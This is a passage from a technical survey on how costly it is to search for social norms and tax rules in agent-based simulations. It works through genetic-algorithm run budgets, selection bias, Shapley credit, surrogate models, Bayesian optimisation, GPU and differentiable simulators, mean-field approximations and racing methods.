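Another option is to find norms by a faster method, such as a genetic algorithm, and use logic only to check them. This works well when agents can't break the norms. Wu and colleagues note that checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. But when agents are self-interested and have LTL goals, checking is no faster in the worst case, because predicting what they will do is as hard as designing a tax for them. According to Gutierrez and colleagues, even deciding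 whether an existing game has an equilibrium that meets an LTL objective is complete for doubly exponential time.

Proofs about equilibria also apply only to agents that play equilibrium strategies, which the people in Fehr and Gächter's experiment often didn't do. Formal proof is therefore most convincing when agents cannot break the norms and the system is small enough to model completely, as with the access rules for a shared storage device.

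## What search costs as systems grow, and ways to cut it

Simulation spares the designer the huge models that a proof requires, but a search can take millions of runs. Montes and Sierra published the settings of their genetic algorithm for tax codes, which are enough to work out its maximum budget:

- 100 norm sets × 500 generations = 50,000 norm sets to score
- 50,000 norm sets × 500 runs each = 25 million runs
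- 25 million runs × 10 rounds = 250 million rounds
- 250 million rounds × 200 agents = 50 billion agent updates

Some of their searches took less computation than this. Those for equality and fairness stopped once a norm set scored above 0.9. The searches for the product and balanced norms never reached that score, so each must have lasted at least 50 generations, or about 2.5 million runs.

Even the maximum of 25 million runs is practical when agents are this simple, taking about seven hours on one processor if each run takes a millisecond. If the agents make decisions and each run takes a second, the same search takes 289 days.

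### What makes the cost grow

Montes and Sierra expect the cost to rise with the size of the society, but leave the rate of growth to future work. Part of the answer follows from how the search works:

| Change | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|
| Twice as many agents | Doubles, or quadruples if every agent interacts with every other |
| Twice as many rounds per run | Doubles |
| Half the sampling error | Quadruples, because it takes four times as many runs |
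| One more value, scored on the same runs | Barely changes |
| One more value, with its own search | Adds a whole search |
| One more quantity with ten settings | Multiplies by ten if the designer tests every combination |

The effect of extra norms is hardest to predict for a genetic algorithm. A generation of 100 norm sets takes about the same computation whether each set has three quantities or eleven, but 100 sets cover eleven dimensions much more thinly than three, so the search will probably need more candidates, more generations or both. Searching for trade-offs between more values can also take a larger population. Riad and colleagues roughly doubled theirs when they went from two values to five.

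Search takes even more computation when agents have to relearn for each candidate. In the simulation by Karten and colleagues, 100 workers need 128 steps to adapt to a tax schedule, so scoring one schedule takes 12,800 decisions. Their standard run of 3,000 steps is long enough to score only about 23 schedules. Scoring 50,000 schedules once each would take 640 million decisions, each requiring a call to a language model.

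Giving agents less time to adapt is a poor way to shorten the search. When Karten and colleagues cut each tax year from 128 steps to 8, their search took 310 steps instead of 6,000, but the planner found much worse tax schedules. If the model is small enough, the designer can calculate the agents' best responses exactly instead of having the agents learn them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found that where exact calculation is possible, it generally performs at least as well as learning from samples.

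Language-model agents also cost money. Kumar and colleagues ran about 180 simulations and spent $50 to $100 in fees on one search for a constitution. Each simulation has at most 180 agent turns, so a turn costs roughly 0.15 to 0.3 cents. At that price, the 50 billion agent updates in the tax search would cost between about $75 million and $155 million. Designers who use language models can afford far fewer runs, so chance affects their results more.

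### Why the winner looks better than it is

The standard error of an estimate from simulated runs is the estimate's typical distance from the true average. It equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. Scores between −1 and +1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, so with 500 runs the standard error is at most 1/√500 ≈ 0.045.

It is this large only if half the runs score −1 and half score +1. Under the best norms for fairness, 96.5% of the ten evaders on average finish in the poorest fifth. If the evaders' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.12 and the standard error is about 0.005.

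Choosing the highest of many estimates makes the error worse, because a candidate whose estimate is too high by chance is more likely to be chosen. Suppose a designer has ten norm sets, and a run under any of them is equally likely to score +1 or −1, so each has a true alignment of 0. If the designer tests each one twice, any given norm set has a one in four chance of scoring a perfect +1 both times. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

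Fresh runs of the winner show this, since they average 0. The designer has to leave the two lucky original runs out of the final score, because averaging them with eight fresh runs would still give an expected score of 0.2.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with 500 runs per candidate. If all the norm sets were equally good and the standard error were 0.045, the best estimate would be about 0.11 too high with 100 norm sets and about 0.19 too high with 50,000. With a standard error of 0.005, these errors fall to 0.01 and 0.02. The product norms' reported score of 0.66 is about 0.04 higher than their separate scores for equality and fairness imply, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

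Designers can also make comparisons less noisy by testing every norm set with the same starting wealth and random draws. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, similarly compared search methods using the same random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random draws). The final score should still use new seeds, because the winning norm set may happen to suit the old ones.

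### Tuning and crediting norms one at a time

With ten settings for each of the 11 free quantities in the tax code, tuning one quantity at a time requires testing 110 norm sets instead of 100 billion. But, as the fairness norms showed, it can miss norms that work only in combination.

A reasonable compromise is to tune closely linked norms as a group. For example, ten detection rates and ten fines make only 100 pairs to test.

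Working out how much credit each norm deserves can take more runs than the search itself. Computing exact Shapley values means scoring every possible set of norms, and the number of sets doubles with each norm added. At 500 runs per set, four norms take 8,000 runs, but twenty take 524 million, 21 times the maximum for the entire tax search.

To make this manageable, the designer can average a norm's contribution over a random sample of orders instead of every possible order, which gives an unbiased estimate. With 20 norms and 200 random orders, the designer has to score at most 3,802 norm sets instead of 1,048,576. If a norm's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of its credit is 0.2/√200 ≈ 0.014, plus some noise from the simulation. The contributions in each order add up to the total gain, so the estimated credits do too.

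Montes and Sierra had only four norms, so they could calculate everything exactly. The argument for sampling with larger norm sets is based on this arithmetic, not on experiments with norms.

### Predicting scores instead of simulating them

A surrogate is a cheap statistical model that learns to predict a candidate's score from the candidates already simulated. Habtemariam and Lee added one to a genetic algorithm with 50 candidates and 50 generations:

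1. Simulate the first 50 candidates and train the surrogate on their scores.
2. Produce 50 new candidates and let the surrogate rank them.
3. Simulate only the top 25.
4. Retrain the surrogate on the new results and go back to step 2.

This takes 50 + 49 × 25 = 1,275 evaluations instead of 2,500. Repeated simulation is essential because a search that relies on the surrogate alone can settle on a candidate that scores well only because the surrogate's prediction is wrong.

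They tested the method on calibration, which means finding the settings that make a model reproduce given data. One test model simulated traders in a financial market and the other simulated economic growth. The best combinations of surrogate, search method and error measure took 32.1% and 61.1% less time than the best search without a surrogate. Their errors were also 20.0% and 63.8% smaller, but these are the best of 40 combinations, so the selection problem described above applies. On the growth model, no type of surrogate made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. On the market model, the two simplest types made the genetic algorithm significantly less accurate.

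The time saved is therefore more certain than any gain in accuracy. The same screening would cut the tax search's maximum from 25 million runs to about 12.5 million. A trained surrogate can also estimate each quantity's contribution to the score without further simulation, as Habtemariam and Lee did with Shapley values. For norms, these estimates could be unreliable near the do-nothing baseline, because most of a search's runs test much better norm sets.

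Bayesian optimisation relies more heavily on predictions and simulates only one new candidate at a time. In *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, Munson, Dey and Mak (2026) used it to set policy in a simulated society, which is norm synthesis, though they don't call it that. Up to 200 agents gather and trade two resources, sugar and spice, and die if they run out of either. Sugar causes pollution. The designer chooses a tax on trading sugar, a tax on consuming it, and a pollution level above which nobody may harvest it.

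Their surrogate, a Gaussian process, gives both a predicted score and a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. The next policy to simulate is the one with the highest expected improvement. When a lower score is better, this is

EI = (best − predicted) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), with z = (best − predicted) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the prediction, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose the lowest Gini index so far is 0.20. Policy A has a predicted index of 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and policy B has 0.21 with 0.05. The expected improvement is 0.011 for A and 0.015 for B. The method tests B, although B will probably turn out worse than the current best, because it has a better chance of being much lower.

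Munson and colleagues simulated 105 policies 150 times each, or 15,750 runs, and usually found a good solution after about 60 steps. The search for the highest welfare took nearly three hours on 32 processor cores. In a shorter comparison of 50 steps, Bayesian optimisation reached a Gini index of about 0.170, while choosing policies at random reached 0.205. The total is far fewer than 25 million runs, but the search had only three quantities to set, and Bayesian optimisation works best when there are few.

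They also found that, whether the objective was welfare, survival or equality, the best policy depended on facts a designer may not know, such as how much pollution sugar causes. A designer who considers five pollution rates plausible may therefore have to run five searches.

Efficient search doesn't make up for a bad value function. The policy with the lowest Gini index left only 1% of the 200 agents alive. The index measured inequality only among survivors, so it would be perfect if just one agent survived.

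### Faster simulators

The 500 runs of a norm set are independent, as are the 100 norm sets in a generation, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on thousands of runs together. A GPU performs the same calculation on many numbers at once. The generations still have to run one after another. With enough parallel hardware, a genetic algorithm may finish sooner than Bayesian optimisation even if it uses many more runs, because Bayesian optimisation normally waits for each result before choosing the next candidate.

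*JaxMARL-BC* (2026) presents a GPU-based simulator that trains economies of hundreds of thousands of learning agents and cuts training time from hours to seconds. This would help most with the time spent on relearning, although the simulator is built for macroeconomic modelling and doesn't search for norms. *DEpiABS* (2026) reports that DeepABM, an epidemic simulator, ran 200 times faster than equivalent models in Mesa, a popular Python framework. Munson and colleagues built their society in Mesa, so searches like theirs may be able to run much faster, but a speedup in one model doesn't guarantee the same speedup in another.

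Differentiable simulators also reduce the number of runs a search needs, because they calculate the gradient for every quantity at once. Without one, a designer with 11 quantities would have to simulate 12 norm sets to estimate the gradient: the original, and one with each quantity slightly changed.

Montes and Sierra avoided gradient-based methods because their alignment score isn't differentiable. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways around this problem. The first lets agents make ordinary choices during the simulation, but calculates the effect of a change as if each agent had chosen a mix of all its options, with more weight on the better ones. A setting called the temperature controls how even the weights are. In a test on a 50-step random walk, a low temperature gave estimates that were right on average but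 extremely noisy. A high temperature gave consistent estimates, but their error grew with every step. A medium temperature worked well, but the best setting may differ between models.

The second method calculates how likely a small change is to flip a random event, then multiplies that probability by the effect of the flip. For example, raising the catch rate from 44% to 45% catches about 1.8% of the evaders who would otherwise have escaped. This method avoids the drift, but a large society has too many possible flips to follow, so the program must sample them, which adds noise.

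Quera-Bofarull and colleagues used gradients to calibrate three classic models and found this more efficient than equivalent gradient-free methods. Yang and colleagues' meta-gradient method is the closest precedent for incentives, though it takes gradients through the agents' learning instead of the simulator. A designer would have to rewrite the tax society's simulator to make it differentiable, including replacing the step that sorts agents into five wealth groups with a smooth version.

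### Replacing a crowd with an average

A mean-field approximation replaces individual agents with the distribution of their states. Each type of agent responds to the population as a whole, so the amount of computation depends on the number of types rather than the number of agents. In the tax society, a designer could follow the average law-abiding agent and the average evader in each wealth group, and the calculation would be the same for 200 agents as for 200 million.

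The approximation improves as the population grows, because individual luck averages out. With a catch rate of 45%, the share of evaders caught in a round typically differs from 45% by 16 percentage points when there are ten evaders, and by half a point when there are 10,000. Mean-field methods are therefore most accurate in large societies, where ordinary simulation takes the most computation.

Mean-field approximations can fail when a few agents matter a great deal. In the AI Economist, for example, a model that averaged the workers together would have missed how a tax on the best builder lowered other workers' incomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists mean-field games as a method for macroeconomic models with large populations. For norm synthesis, it would be sensible to compare the approximation with a full simulation on a few norm sets before relying on it in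 a search.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Most norm sets in an early generation are clearly bad, and a designer doesn't need 500 runs to see this. Racing methods give every candidate a few runs, drop the weakest and spend the remaining runs on the others. For example, a designer could

- run all 100 norm sets 50 times each (5,000 runs),
- run the best 25 another 150 times each (3,750 runs),
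- run the best five another 300 times each (1,500 runs).

This takes 10,250 runs instead of 50,000, and the five finalists still get 500 each. A good norm set could be eliminated if it scores poorly by chance in the first round, when the standard error can be as high as 0.14. That happens only if at least 25 others score higher, so the designer can lower the risk by keeping more candidates.

Kumar and colleagues used a very simple form of racing when they ran each new constitution twice and the winner eight more times. Their search shows that the approach is practical, but not how often two runs led them to reject a better constitution. Racing is especially useful with language-model agents, because model calls account for most of the cost and a faster simulator doesn't reduce it. It also works directly on written rules, whereas a designer would have to turn the rules into numbers before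 a surrogate could predict their scores.
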